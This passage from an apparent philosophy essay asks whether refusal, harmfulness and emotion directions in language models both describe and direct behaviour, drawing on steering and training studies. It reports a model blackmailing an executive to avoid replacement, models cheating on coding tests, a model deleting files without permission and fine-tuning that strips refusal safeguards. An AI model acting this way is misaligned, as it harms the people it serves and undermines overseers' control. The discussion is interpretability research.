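The features common to different refusals are a more promising candidate. If the same features are active whether the model's stated reason is confusion, the law or its lack of a childhood, then one state contributes to declining while the rest of the activation determines how the model declines. This resembles the monkey's premotor state, which contributes to grasping with whichever fingers are available. Refusals also increase gradually with stronger steering, which roughly fits Ward's requirement of a specific contribution. Whether this is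 enough depends on whether different ways of refusing count as different behaviors. They might be more like the different junctions through which a motoneuron can make the same muscle contract.

The bomb example suggests that the refusal direction may be only a trigger for refusing words. With the direction added, the model answered "No" when asked whether a request to make a bomb could cause harm. This answer was false, whereas we would expect the model to withhold an answer if the direction represented declining as the thing to do. One could reply that the prompt allowed only two answers and that "No" was the closest to a refusal, so more varied cases are needed. Experimenters could add the same direction while asking for a poem, a table, a translation or a piece of code. The direction would look like a directive if the model found a fitting way to withhold what the user wanted each time,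 and like a trigger if the model gave the same apology every time or put "no" where it made no sense.

The remaining test asks whether a state has the function of producing the response. Steering and ablation show what a direction does in a finished model, whereas its function depends on why training kept it, so the entries for that test in this table are the least secure:

| Direction | Success depends on a condition | Function of producing refusal | No component usable alone | More than a trigger |
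|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | Yes, harm or something close to it | Unclear | No | No, since it serves no one outcome |
| Refusal | Probably, but broader than harm | Probably | Probably in OLMo-3, doubtful in Llama-3.1 | Not shown |

The harmfulness direction is therefore best understood as a description that several processes can use, not as a PPR. The refusal direction could still be a PPR, but the evidence fits at least as well with it being a trigger. Arditi and colleagues probably found either a mixture of the harmfulness and refusal directions or a refusal direction that correlated with harm because of the requests they compared.

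These results are awkward for the thesis that a state gets its evaluative content from directing behavior. If the thesis were right, we might expect the state most closely tied to refusing to be the one that presents requests as harmful. In these models, a separate state tracks harm, and the model can use it without refusing. The refusal state responds to requests with missing attachments as well as to requests about nerve agents. Carruthers's position fits better because it allows a state to get evaluative content from uses other than directing behavior, such as answering a question about harm.

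A supporter of the thesis can still argue that the harmfulness direction has its content because it once helped produce refusals that people rewarded, even if the model now uses it more widely. The experiments also do not settle how evaluative that content is. Reblitz-Richardson found that about 85% of the harm direction in GPT-OSS-20B lies outside the directions that carry moral content. If that is typical, the direction may represent a request as dangerous but not as wrong.

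## Experiments on emotion vectors in a language model

The harmfulness direction seems to describe requests, while a separate refusal direction seems to produce refusals. Fear looked like a better candidate for a single state that both describes a situation and directs behavior, and language models also have directions for fear and many other emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic reported in April 2026 that such directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 vary with the situation in a text and also change what the model does. They do not claim that the model feels anything.

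### Vectors from stories

The team started from 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "afraid" and "brooding". They had the model write short stories in which a character experiences one of these emotions, and told it not to name the emotion. The model wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion, or 205,200 in total. The team ran the stories back through the model and, for each emotion, averaged its activations from the fiftieth token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then subtracted the average over all the emotions and the main patterns in neutral text, which left one vector per emotion.

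The "afraid" vector therefore captures what distinguishes stories about fear from stories about other emotions. The stories are about invented characters, so this procedure does not select for states that affect the assistant's own behavior.

Vectors for similar emotions point in similar directions. They differ mainly in valence, and their order along this dimension has a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) found much the same arrangement in a version of Gemma 2 27B without assistant training, with a correlation of 0.72. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) found correlations of up to 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B and 0.76 in Apertus-8B. A second dimension, arousal or intensity, was less reliable in both replications.

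This arrangement is weak evidence that a model understands emotional situations, because simple patterns in which words occur together could produce much of it. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) identified the emotions in online comments by averaging each comment's word vectors, which did not change with context. This method scored about 0.8, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Leaving out every comment that contained an emotion word or a synonym lowered the score by only about 0.01.

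### Changing only the dose

A better test keeps the words almost the same and changes what they imply. Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model the message "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", with different values of X. They took readings at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the reading for "afraid" went up and the reading for "calm" went down. Hong (2026) reports that readings in Llama 3.1 8B also vary with such quantities.

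A second version of the test makes it less likely that large numbers alone explain the result. In this version, the user feels great, has taken either 1,000 or 8,000 mg, and asks for help getting more. Changing the digit from 1 to 8 made no clear difference in early layers. In later layers, which can combine the number with the rest of the message, the larger dose raised the reading for "terrified".

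This reading was already higher on the user's own words, even though the user isn't terrified, so the vector can't simply be describing what the speaker feels. It seems closer to describing a danger, or a situation in which fear would be appropriate. A message about a burglar and a dying phone also raised the "afraid" reading without mentioning fear. This is a little like the constancy Schroeter and colleagues wanted from emotions, where one state responds to the same danger even when the signs of it are quite different.

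### Which activity the model prefers

To find out whether the vectors affect choices, Sofroniew and colleagues described 64 activities and asked the model which of two it would prefer, for all 4,032 ordered pairs. They recorded whether "A" or "B" was the more likely answer and used these choices to calculate Elo scores, as in chess, where an activity gains points when it is preferred to another. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

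The researchers also asked the model how it would feel about each activity and took readings on the words describing the activity. Readings for "blissful" correlated with the Elo scores at 0.71, and those for "hostile" at −0.74.

In the steering experiment, the researchers added an emotion vector on the words for half of the activities and left the other half unsteered. The "blissful" vector raised the average score of the steered activities by 212 points, and the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that was evenly matched with another before steering would win about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across 35 vectors, how well a vector's reading predicted preferences correlated at 0.85 with how much steering with it changed those preferences.

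The vectors' predictions closely match their effects, but this isn't 35 independent pieces of evidence, because the vectors differ mainly in valence. If only valence affected the choices, pleasant emotions would raise the scores, unpleasant ones would lower them, and the correlation would still be high.

The link between valence and preference is less clear in later models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published with the model in 2026, compares four Claude models on 3,600 tasks. Preference correlated with arousal at 0.35 to 0.43, but with valence at only −0.14 to 0.22. In Claude Opus 4.6, even higher "enraged" readings were associated with preferred tasks. Anthropic suggests that this is because the models often prefer hard problems or helping people in difficult circumstances. The difference from earlier results may also be partly due to measurement, since these readings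 came from the token just before the reply rather than from the task description.

### Seeming better or just getting picked

Steering on the words for an activity could affect the model's choice in several ways, all of which would produce the same Elo scores. It might change how the model interprets the activity, or make the model evaluate the same activity as better or worse. It might also just make the model pick whichever activity was steered, in which case the vector would direct the choice without describing anything.

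In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) ran an experiment that helps to separate them. They used seven open models and a single direction running from unpleasant to pleasant states. Each model first wrote about visits to two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7". The researchers then had the model reprocess the finished text and steered it only during the passages about one zone. Finally, they switched the steering off and asked which zone it would continue in.

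The text was identical in every condition, so any difference had to come from what the model had stored while processing it. In five of the seven models, pleasant steering made the model more likely to choose the steered zone, and unpleasant steering made it less likely. The effect reversed when Berg and Kaiser asked which zone the model would rather avoid. If steering had simply made the model more likely to name the steered zone, it would have done so for both questions.

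The steering also didn't seem to change what the models took the passages to say, since most could still repeat a passage word for word about as accurately as before. Most likely, the steering made the zone seem better or worse, and the question then determined what the model did with this information.

The information was available for other purposes too. In the three models tested, steering had about the same effect on the model's choice when the passages described visits by a woman named Maya. Steering also changed the model's predictions about which zone a third person, who had visited neither, would choose. Berg and Kaiser conclude that the steered state becomes mainly a value of the zone, not a record of how the model felt there.

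Another of their experiments gives some evidence that the vectors have a directive side. They steered the model OLMo-2-32B while it had access to a tool that would remove the steering. At the strongest unpleasant setting, the model used the tool in about 35% of turns, compared with about 7% for random directions and 4–5% for pleasant steering. This resembles the command "Less of me!" that Barlassina and Khan Hayward find in unpleasant experiences. But the steering may only have led the model to represent its situation as bad, which would give it a reason to use the tool even without a command.

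In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) started from choices rather than emotions. They define an evaluative representation as a representation of how favorable something is to the model in its current context. In Gemma-3-27B, they found a direction that predicts which tasks the model chooses. Harmless tasks normally scored an average of 4.52 points higher on this direction than harmful ones, but when they told the model to play an evil character, harmful tasks scored 1.15 points higher, so the direction doesn't just describe harm. When they added the direction to one task and subtracted it from another, the model chose the first about 99% of the time. Reversing the signs reduced this to about 1%.

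Evaluation and choice are closely connected here, but a high rating needn't be an instruction. Butlin pointed out that a score that a later mechanism compares with other scores can have the same effect as a command when nothing competes with it.

### Blackmail and cheating

Sofroniew and colleagues also tested how the vectors affect serious misconduct. In one scenario, the model works as an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns that another system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 used the affair to blackmail the executive in 22% of trials, though the released version rarely does. Goldenberg and Gross (2026) report in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that steering toward "desperate" and away from "calm" raised the blackmail rate to 72%, and steering the opposite way reduced it to 0%.

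In another evaluation, the model had to write programs that could pass their tests only by cheating. The reading for "desperate" rose with each failure, spiked when the model considered a cheat, and fell once the cheat passed the tests. Sofroniew and colleagues found that steering toward "desperate" increased cheating and steering toward "calm" reduced it, with rates ranging from about 5% to about 70%.

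This looks like one of Cochrane's feedback loops, in which a problem activates a state, which promotes a response that removes the problem. But Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, suggests that the vectors may only be proxies for the model's representations of situations, such as having few options left. On this view, those representations drive the model's behavior. Human writers describe such situations in emotional language, so a vector extracted from stories about desperation will overlap with those representations.

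Peiris points out that steering toward "desperate" sometimes made the model cheat while writing calm, methodical prose. Steering away from "calm" led to just as much cheating, but with outbursts in capital letters. She also cites a case in which Mythos Preview confidently presented an incorrect proof while its readings for "hopeful" and "satisfied" rose.

Neither observation is decisive, since a desperate person can write calmly and anyone can be satisfied with a bad proof. If "satisfied" means that the task has gone well, the reading was false, as a description can be. Still, steering can't rule out Peiris's explanation, because adding the "desperate" vector would also add whatever part of the model's representation of the situation overlaps with it. Peiris proposes measuring the emotion vectors in episodes where the model hid its wrongdoing. If their activity stayed flat while features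 for concealment were active, the emotion vectors would be missing something that matters for behavior.

Her objection weakens the label "desperate" more than it weakens the idea that the vector is a pushmi-pullyu representation (PPR), because a state meaning "no options left" could also describe a situation and direct a response to it.

The effects of an emotion also vary with the task. Anthropic found that steering an earlier version of Mythos Preview with "peaceful" and "relaxed" vectors made destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission, more common, while "frustration" and "paranoia" made them less common. The model deliberated less before acting when steered with the pleasant vectors and more when steered with the unpleasant ones. Goldenberg and Gross object that real emotions reorganize attention and decision-making, whereas these vectors only alter output. The change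 in deliberation is a modest reorganization of that kind, although a language model's deliberation is itself output.

The blackmail result has not yet replicated convincingly. *Gemotions*, a replication on the open model Gemma4-31B, ran 100 trials in each condition:

| Steering | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| Away from "calm" | 91% |
| Toward "desperate" | 89% |
| None | 86% |
| Toward "calm" | 82% |

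The order is as expected, but with 100 trials per condition, chance could produce differences of this size. The high rate without steering also left little room for an increase. In Hong's replication on Llama, readings correlated strongly with steering effects on preference, but steering changed behavior in a notably different way than it did in Claude.

Removing emotion directions has had smaller effects. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, had two small Qwen2.5 models classify tweets as positive or negative. A classifier trained only on the models' activations along eight emotion directions was right about 89% of the time for one model and 91% for the other. But removing those directions lowered the models' accuracy by only 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than removing random directions with a matched effect on the activations. On movie reviews,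 the extra loss was even smaller and not statistically reliable. A model can evidently contain a lot of information about emotion that it hardly needs for a closely related task.

### Whose fear it is

When a user is afraid, the "afraid" vector could represent the user's fear or push the model toward a fearful reply. Sofroniew and colleagues tested this with eight messages that call for a reply in a different emotional tone from the user's, such as one in which the user says that AI systems make them nervous. Readings of the emotion vectors at the end of the user's message had a correlation of only 0.11 with readings at the colon before the reply. The "loving" vector rose at the colon in every case, whatever the user seemed to feel.

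The vectors therefore represent whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text. They aren't a lasting record of one character's state, though at later tokens the model can use information stored at earlier ones. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) notes that the model also has separate representations for the current speaker's emotions and the other speaker's. Those for the current speaker overlap with the vectors from stories. Having separate representations would let the model keep track of a user's fear while writing a calm reply.

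So the vector seems to be descriptive when it is active on the user's words. It may describe the user's fear or, as in the overdose example, a danger the user hasn't noticed. It doesn't direct the assistant to act afraid. One could say it directs the assistant to help, but the appropriate help depends on the rest of the conversation. Someone nervous about AI needs a calm answer, and someone hiding from a burglar needs urgent instructions.

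The vector has a different role at the colon just before the reply. Readings there had a correlation of 0.87 with readings over the reply itself, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message. A language model learns to predict text, but when it replies, it also produces the text it predicts. A high "loving" reading at the colon both forecasts an affectionate reply and, if the steering results carry over, helps cause one. The forecast is true if the reply is affectionate, and the directive is satisfied under the same condition. Millikan finds the same structure in human intentions, where what a person expects to do is also what she is to do.

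One direction can therefore describe another speaker's emotion at one point and shape the assistant's reply at the next. It resembles the cells Millikan discusses that fire both for seeing an action and for doing it. But a PPR must describe and direct in the same use, so doing each on a different occasion isn't enough.

### Applying the four tests

The results depend on where the vector is active, so the table separates readings on the user's words from readings just before the reply. It also includes Berg and Kaiser's valence direction.

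| State | Success depends on a condition | Function of producing the response | No component usable alone | More than a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion vector on the user's words | Yes, someone's emotion or a feature of the situation | Unclear | No | No, since it serves no one outcome |
| Emotion vector just before the reply | Probably, the emotional tone of the reply | Unclear | Not shown | Possibly |
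| Valence direction | Probably, how good or bad an option is | Unclear | No | No, since the question sets the outcome |

In general, an emotion vector is not a pushmi-pullyu representation. The model can represent a user's fear without replying fearfully, and it can use the value of a zone to predict what somebody else will choose. On Bauer's account, the descriptive component is therefore available without the directive one. As with the harmfulness direction, the state looks more like information that several processes can use.

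The emotion vector reading just before the reply is the best candidate for a pushmi-pullyu representation. To show that its descriptive and directive roles are inseparable, experimenters would have to test whether the model can use this forecast without acting on it, for example by answering a question about how its reply will sound. If it can, the state fails Bauer's test, as human intentions appear to.

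The evidence on triggers is suggestive but incomplete. The "desperate" vector promotes blackmail in one setting and cheating in another. These could be different means to one outcome, getting out of a predicament, as Ward requires of a directive, or they could be unrelated effects of weaker restraint. The results for the "angry" vector are also hard to interpret. A moderate amount increased blackmail, but a large amount led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. That makes sense if anger directs the model to harm the executive, but not if it directs the model to save itself.

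Researchers could add the "desperate" vector at the same strength in several situations, each with a different way out, such as asking for more time, reporting that a test is impossible, or cheating. The vector would look like a directive to escape if the model took whichever way out worked, and more like a trigger for cheating if the model cheated even when an honest solution was available.

As with refusal, steering a finished model can't settle the function test. But Berg and Kaiser's results bear on whether a state gets its evaluative content from directing behavior. The same steering toward pleasantness made a model more likely to name a zone when asked where to continue, and less likely to name it when asked what to avoid. If the state represents the zone as good in both cases, its evaluative content stays the same while the response changes. This supports Carruthers's view that a state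 can represent value by informing choices, without directing any particular one.

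## Evidence from training: functions, and joining the two roles

Steering shows what a state does in a finished model, but to learn what the state is for, we have to look at how training produced it.

### What training keeps

A network's weights are the adjustable numbers that determine how each layer transforms its input. During training, a program runs the network on an example and computes the loss, a number that is lower for better outputs. It then changes each weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss. Weights persist from one training step to the next, while activations last only as long as the model is processing a text, so any functions that come from training belong first to patterns of weights. Activations could inherit functions from the weights that produce them, as a chameleon's colors get theirs from the mechanism in its skin.

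Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine SmartCredit, a program that gives a loan applicant named Lucie a credit score of 550. Its programmers trained a general-purpose network on millions of old cases, comparing each output with the score a human assessor had given. With different training data, the same network could have evaluated people's political affiliation instead. The training history therefore explains why the network has its particular weights, and Lucie can't learn this by watching the arithmetic. Cappelen and Dever propose that what such a system attributes to a person depends partly on what its states are for.

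Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, compare training with natural selection. Weight patterns that reduce prediction error tend to persist, much as traits that improve fitness do. Unlike random mutations, training updates move the weights toward lower loss. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that this difference doesn't matter, because both processes establish a goal and a difference between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. Millikan's definition seems to support them, since it requires an effect to explain why something persisted but doesn't restrict how variants arise.

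A toy model shows how training could link a description to a response. Suppose a network's tendency to decline depends on a harm reading *h* and a weight *w*:

probability of declining = 1 / (1 + e^(−wh))

If *w* starts at 0, the network declines half of all requests. Suppose the harm reading *h* is 2 for a harmful request and the training example shows a refusal. If the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of declining, its slope with respect to *w* is −(1 − 0.5) × 2 = −1. With a step size of 0.1, training raises *w* to 0.1, and the probability of declining this request rises to 0.55. A harmless request with a harm reading of 0 leaves *w* unchanged. After many such steps, *w* is large because linking the harm reading to declining lowered the loss.

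Suppose the network also has a reading for alarming wording, which is 2 whenever the harm reading is 2. Its weight will grow by the same amount, so we can't tell from the training history which of the two the network was supposed to respond to. Other weights may survive only because nothing in training changed them, so we can't assume that everything in a trained network has a function.

### History without evolution

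Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, gives a looser account of the history a function needs. He bases representation on "task functions". An outcome is a task function of a system if the system produces it robustly and either someone designed the system to produce it or some process has stabilized it. That process can be natural selection, learning from feedback, or the outcome's contribution to an organism's survival.

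Learning can produce a function without evolution. Shea's example is a rat that learns to press a lever that stimulates the reward centers in its brain. Pressing the lever makes the rat less likely to survive and reproduce, but the rat has still acquired a new task function. Only the third process requires an organism, so feedback during training could give a language model functions too. Shea also allows for degrees of robustness. An assistant that declines harmful requests worded in many different ways is fairly robust, though some attacks still get past its training.

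Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, discuss Shea's view using Davidson's "Swampman", a molecule-for-molecule copy of a man created when lightning strikes a swamp. If content requires an evolutionary history, Swampman's states have no content. On Shea's view, his states have no settled content at first but can acquire it as he learns from feedback. Landau and Keren conclude that a language model's lack of an evolutionary history need not prevent it from representing things.

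The philosopher Rosa Cao observes that theories based on history fit poorly with scientific practice, because they make representation depend on how a system came about and not just on how it works now. If a random number generator happened to produce the same weights as training, every probe and steering experiment would give the same results on both networks, yet on Millikan's theory only the trained one would represent anything. This counts against the theory, but anyone who gives up history needs another way to say when a state is mistaken. And because steering would give the same results on both networks, it could never settle on its own what function a state has.

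*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (Wu, 2026) raises a different doubt. It distinguishes statistical encodings, which compress regularities in data, from states that a system uses in ways sensitive to what they are about. It argues that teleosemantics already assumes a system organized to use its states in the second way, and so can't explain how such a system first arises. That a model uses its harm state both to answer questions about harm and to refuse requests is some evidence of the second kind of use. But the training history doesn't guarantee it, because training would presumably preserve any encoding that lowered the loss.

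### Predicting text and satisfying raters

Most assistants are trained in two stages, and success means something different in each. In the first, called pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token of existing text. Suppose a story contains the words "The growl came closer, and Anna began to". A model that represents Anna's fear can give more probability to "tremble" and less to "yawn". Training would keep such a state because it helps to predict what frightened people do, and the prediction normally succeeds only if Anna is afraid in the story. The model gets no reward for avoiding threats. The state helps with prediction, which is already the model's task, so on Millikan's account it describes without directing. This fits Hollowell's finding that a model without assistant training arranges emotions in much the same way as Claude.

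Goldstein and Levinstein argue that representing the world could be an efficient way to predict text, such as a physics textbook. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) points out, however, that a model could learn to predict text in an artificial language whose expressions referred to nothing. Good prediction alone therefore doesn't show that a model represents the world.

In the second stage, people compare pairs of replies, a separate network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores guide further training. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, applies Shea's theory to both stages. He imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków but few people hear about it. "Warsaw" is still the most likely continuation of "the capital of Poland is", so giving that answer is a success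 for a model trained only to predict text but a failure for one that people have trained to answer truthfully. Williams argues that human feedback selects against bad answers because of what they mean.

The same difference applies to harm. During pretraining, a recipe for poison is a perfect continuation if the author wrote it. In the second stage, raters can mark it down because of what it would help someone do. That leaves open whether the model's states track harm or only the raters' disapproval. Williams suggests a kind of experiment that could help, which is to adjust a state to match one candidate content more closely, then another, and see which change improves performance more. For an assistant, the candidates could be actual harm and what raters think is harmful. The experiment would need a measure of success that fits the training, and requests on which the two candidates differ.

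*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* doubts that this later training supplies functions involving the world, because later training isn't what makes language models so capable. GPT-3 outperformed earlier fine-tuned models on many tasks without being fine-tuned itself. This is a good point about general ability, but functions belong to particular traits, and later training explains why an assistant declines requests much better than it explains general ability. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) is more open to the idea that human feedback supplies such functions. It questions whether training involves the right kind of selection, but notes that learning may be enough on Shea's view.

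The behavior that later training rewards can also change. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes older refusal training as teaching models when to refuse based on the intent a request seems to reveal, which is brittle when users hide their intent. The newer method rewards replies for being as helpful as possible within a safety policy. If a request permits no safe answer, the model should refuse and, if possible, suggest something safer. The rewarded outcome thus changes from declining to giving a safe reply, which can take several forms. A state that led the model to whichever form suited the request would come closer to meeting Ward's condition for a directive than one that only produced refusals.

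### Can a description become a directive?

Millikan thought undivided representations came first and that pure descriptions developed from them. In a language model the order may be reversed, because pretraining produces descriptions and later training attaches responses to them.

Shea's discussion of conditioning suggests how this could work. When an animal learns that two stimuli go together, the association at first has only the very general function of tracking something useful. Once the association guides behavior and feedback stabilizes that behavior, the association can acquire a much more specific function.

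Something similar happens when a person learns to drive. At first she sees that the light is red, remembers the rule and brakes. After a few months, seeing the red light makes her brake without any intermediate step, so a perception that once only described the light now also has the directive function of making her stop. Yet she can still use it for other purposes, such as telling a passenger that the light is red, so it fails Bauer's test for a pushmi-pullyu representation (PPR).

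Later training could affect a model's harm state in a similar way, or it could leave the state unchanged and only strengthen the weights that read it. The state would then be like the belief about the umbrella when one more person consults it. The case for a directive function would be stronger if training also reshaped the state around the response. Experimenters could test this by comparing the harmfulness direction before and after assistant training. If the direction began to respond to harmless but forbidden requests, such as those for voting advice, that would suggest that training had shaped it to produce refusals. If it continued to track harm, training probably only strengthened the weights that read it.

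Zhao and colleagues report that fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions has little effect on their internal judgment of harm. This suggests that the descriptive side can survive without the response, since the result would be surprising if the harm state and the tendency to refuse were a single state. The harm state may still have a directive function, because a state can keep a function it no longer performs.

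### Training the two directions together

Chua and colleagues treat the separation between harmfulness and refusal as a weakness that training could fix. They found that some attacks lower only a model's refusal reading, some lower only its harm reading, and others lower both. Even when a model did not detect harm in the request, it often detected harm in its own reply while writing it.

Their method, HARC (for "Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling"), therefore trains the model at both points. The researchers compute harmfulness and refusal directions for the prompt and another pair for the first 32 tokens of the reply. For a harmful prompt, the coupling loss is:

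loss = max(0, 0.5 − harm reading) + max(0, 0.5 − refusal reading)

Each reading is the cosine similarity between an activation and the relevant direction. The loss reaches zero when both readings are at least 0.5. For harmless prompts, a similar formula penalizes any positive reading. Two other parts of the training reward refusals of harmful requests and keep the model's answers to harmless ones close to what they were before training.

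The researchers tested the method on two sizes of Llama and two of Qwen. A language model graded replies to four kinds of attack, and the table gives the average score, from 0 if the tested model always declines to 1 if it always complies fully. The table also gives the percentage of harmless requests the tested model refused in one standard test.

| Model | Attack score before | Attack score after | Harmless refused before | Harmless refused after |
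|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.430 | 0.092 | 10.9% | 3.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.632 | 0.133 | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.618 | 0.064 | 4.8% | 6.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.523 | 0.148 | 0.4% | 3.5% |

The smaller models became much harder to attack while refusing fewer harmless requests, and their average scores on general ability barely changed. The larger models also resisted attacks better but refused harmless requests slightly more often. In a second test of mistaken refusals, the larger Qwen's rate rose from 2.7% to 14.8%.

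Not all of the improvement comes from the coupling. Chua and colleagues also trained versions of the smaller models without some parts of the method and tested them on three of the four kinds of attack:

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.492 | 0.631 |
| Examples of refusals | 0.180 | 0.312 |
| Refusals, with harmless answers kept stable | 0.233 | 0.400 |
| The same, plus coupling | 0.120 | 0.173 |

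Ordinary training on refusals accounted for much of the reduction, and adding the coupling loss roughly halved what remained. The method helped least against a kind of attack that hides the harm so well that the model processes the prompt much like a harmless one. There was little harm signal to strengthen, so the smaller Llama's score for that attack fell only from 0.350 to 0.290.

Chua and colleagues also examined the directions in Mistral, Phi-3 and Gemma 2, bringing the total to five model families. In all five, harmfulness and refusal separated during the reply, and each direction at least partly matched its counterpart in the prompt. How far the two separated in the prompt varied by family. The evidence that coupling works comes only from Llama and Qwen, since the results for the other three families concern only how models represent harm and refusal.

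### One state or a stronger link

The coupling loss adds two separate terms. If a harmful prompt has a refusal reading of 0.1, the refusal term is 0.4 whether the harm reading is 0.1 or 0.5. The loss rewards high readings for both on the same prompts, but it doesn't reward making one depend on the other. Training could satisfy the loss by raising each reading separately, by strengthening a link between them, or by merging them into one state.

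After training, the harmfulness and refusal directions in the trained layers had a much higher cosine similarity. This could happen if the two features merged, or if they stayed separate but became active together. Suppose the first number in a pair is the harm feature's activation and the second is the refusal feature's. Before training, the differences between harmful and harmless prompts might be (1, 0.1) where the researchers measure harm and (0.1, 1) where they measure refusal. The cosine similarity between these directions is 0.20. If training then makes both features active in both places, the differences might become (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1), with a cosine similarity of 0.98. The features are still perpendicular, and other parts of the model could use them separately.

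Interventions on the trained model would be more informative, but Chua and colleagues don't report any. Here is what the three possibilities predict:

| Test after coupling | Both readings raised separately | Stronger link | One merged state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the harm state and count refusals | Same effect as before coupling | Larger effect | Larger effect |
| Remove the refusal state and ask about harm | Answers stay accurate | Answers stay accurate | Answers get worse |
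| Change the harm state while holding the refusal state fixed | Possible | Possible | Impossible |

The first test can detect a stronger link between the two features, but only the other two can show whether the features are linked or merged. As before, the questions about harm should have answers unrelated to refusing. Experimenters would also need directions that don't mix the two features. These are harder to find after coupling because the model now answers fewer harmful requests.

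In *LLM-VA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues try to make a model's willingness to answer a request depend directly on its judgment of whether the request is safe. They found that the direction for answering a request was nearly perpendicular to the direction for judging it safe, so they calculated changes to the weights that would align the two. Even if this works perfectly, the judgment and the willingness could still be separate states, with one causing the other. And because the changes come from a calculation rather than from feedback, the new link would get its function from the researchers' design. Shea allows for such functions but sets them aside when explaining where content originally comes from, because they depend on what the designer had in mind.

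HARC's coupling loss rewards activations for pointing in certain directions, whatever the model goes on to write. This is like breeding hens for the loudness of their food calls without checking whether any chicks come. Weights that persist because of this loss have the function of raising the readings along those directions. Only the training on example refusals rewards refusing itself. Refusing may still be a design function of the coupling, because the researchers wanted the readings to produce refusals, but training on the readings alone doesn't give it that function.

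Even a merged state might not be a PPR. If the coupled model could still sort requests into harmful and harmless without refusing to discuss them, it would be using only the state's descriptive role, and the state would fail Bauer's test. If the model also refused the sorting task, the two roles would be harder to separate, but the model would be a less useful assistant.

A further test could build on an experiment by Chua and colleagues, who trained the coupled Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests. About 160 examples were enough to remove the protection, but they measured only whether attacks succeeded. If the model still represented the requests as harmful while complying, as the models studied by Zhao and colleagues did, it would have kept the description but lost its connection to refusal.
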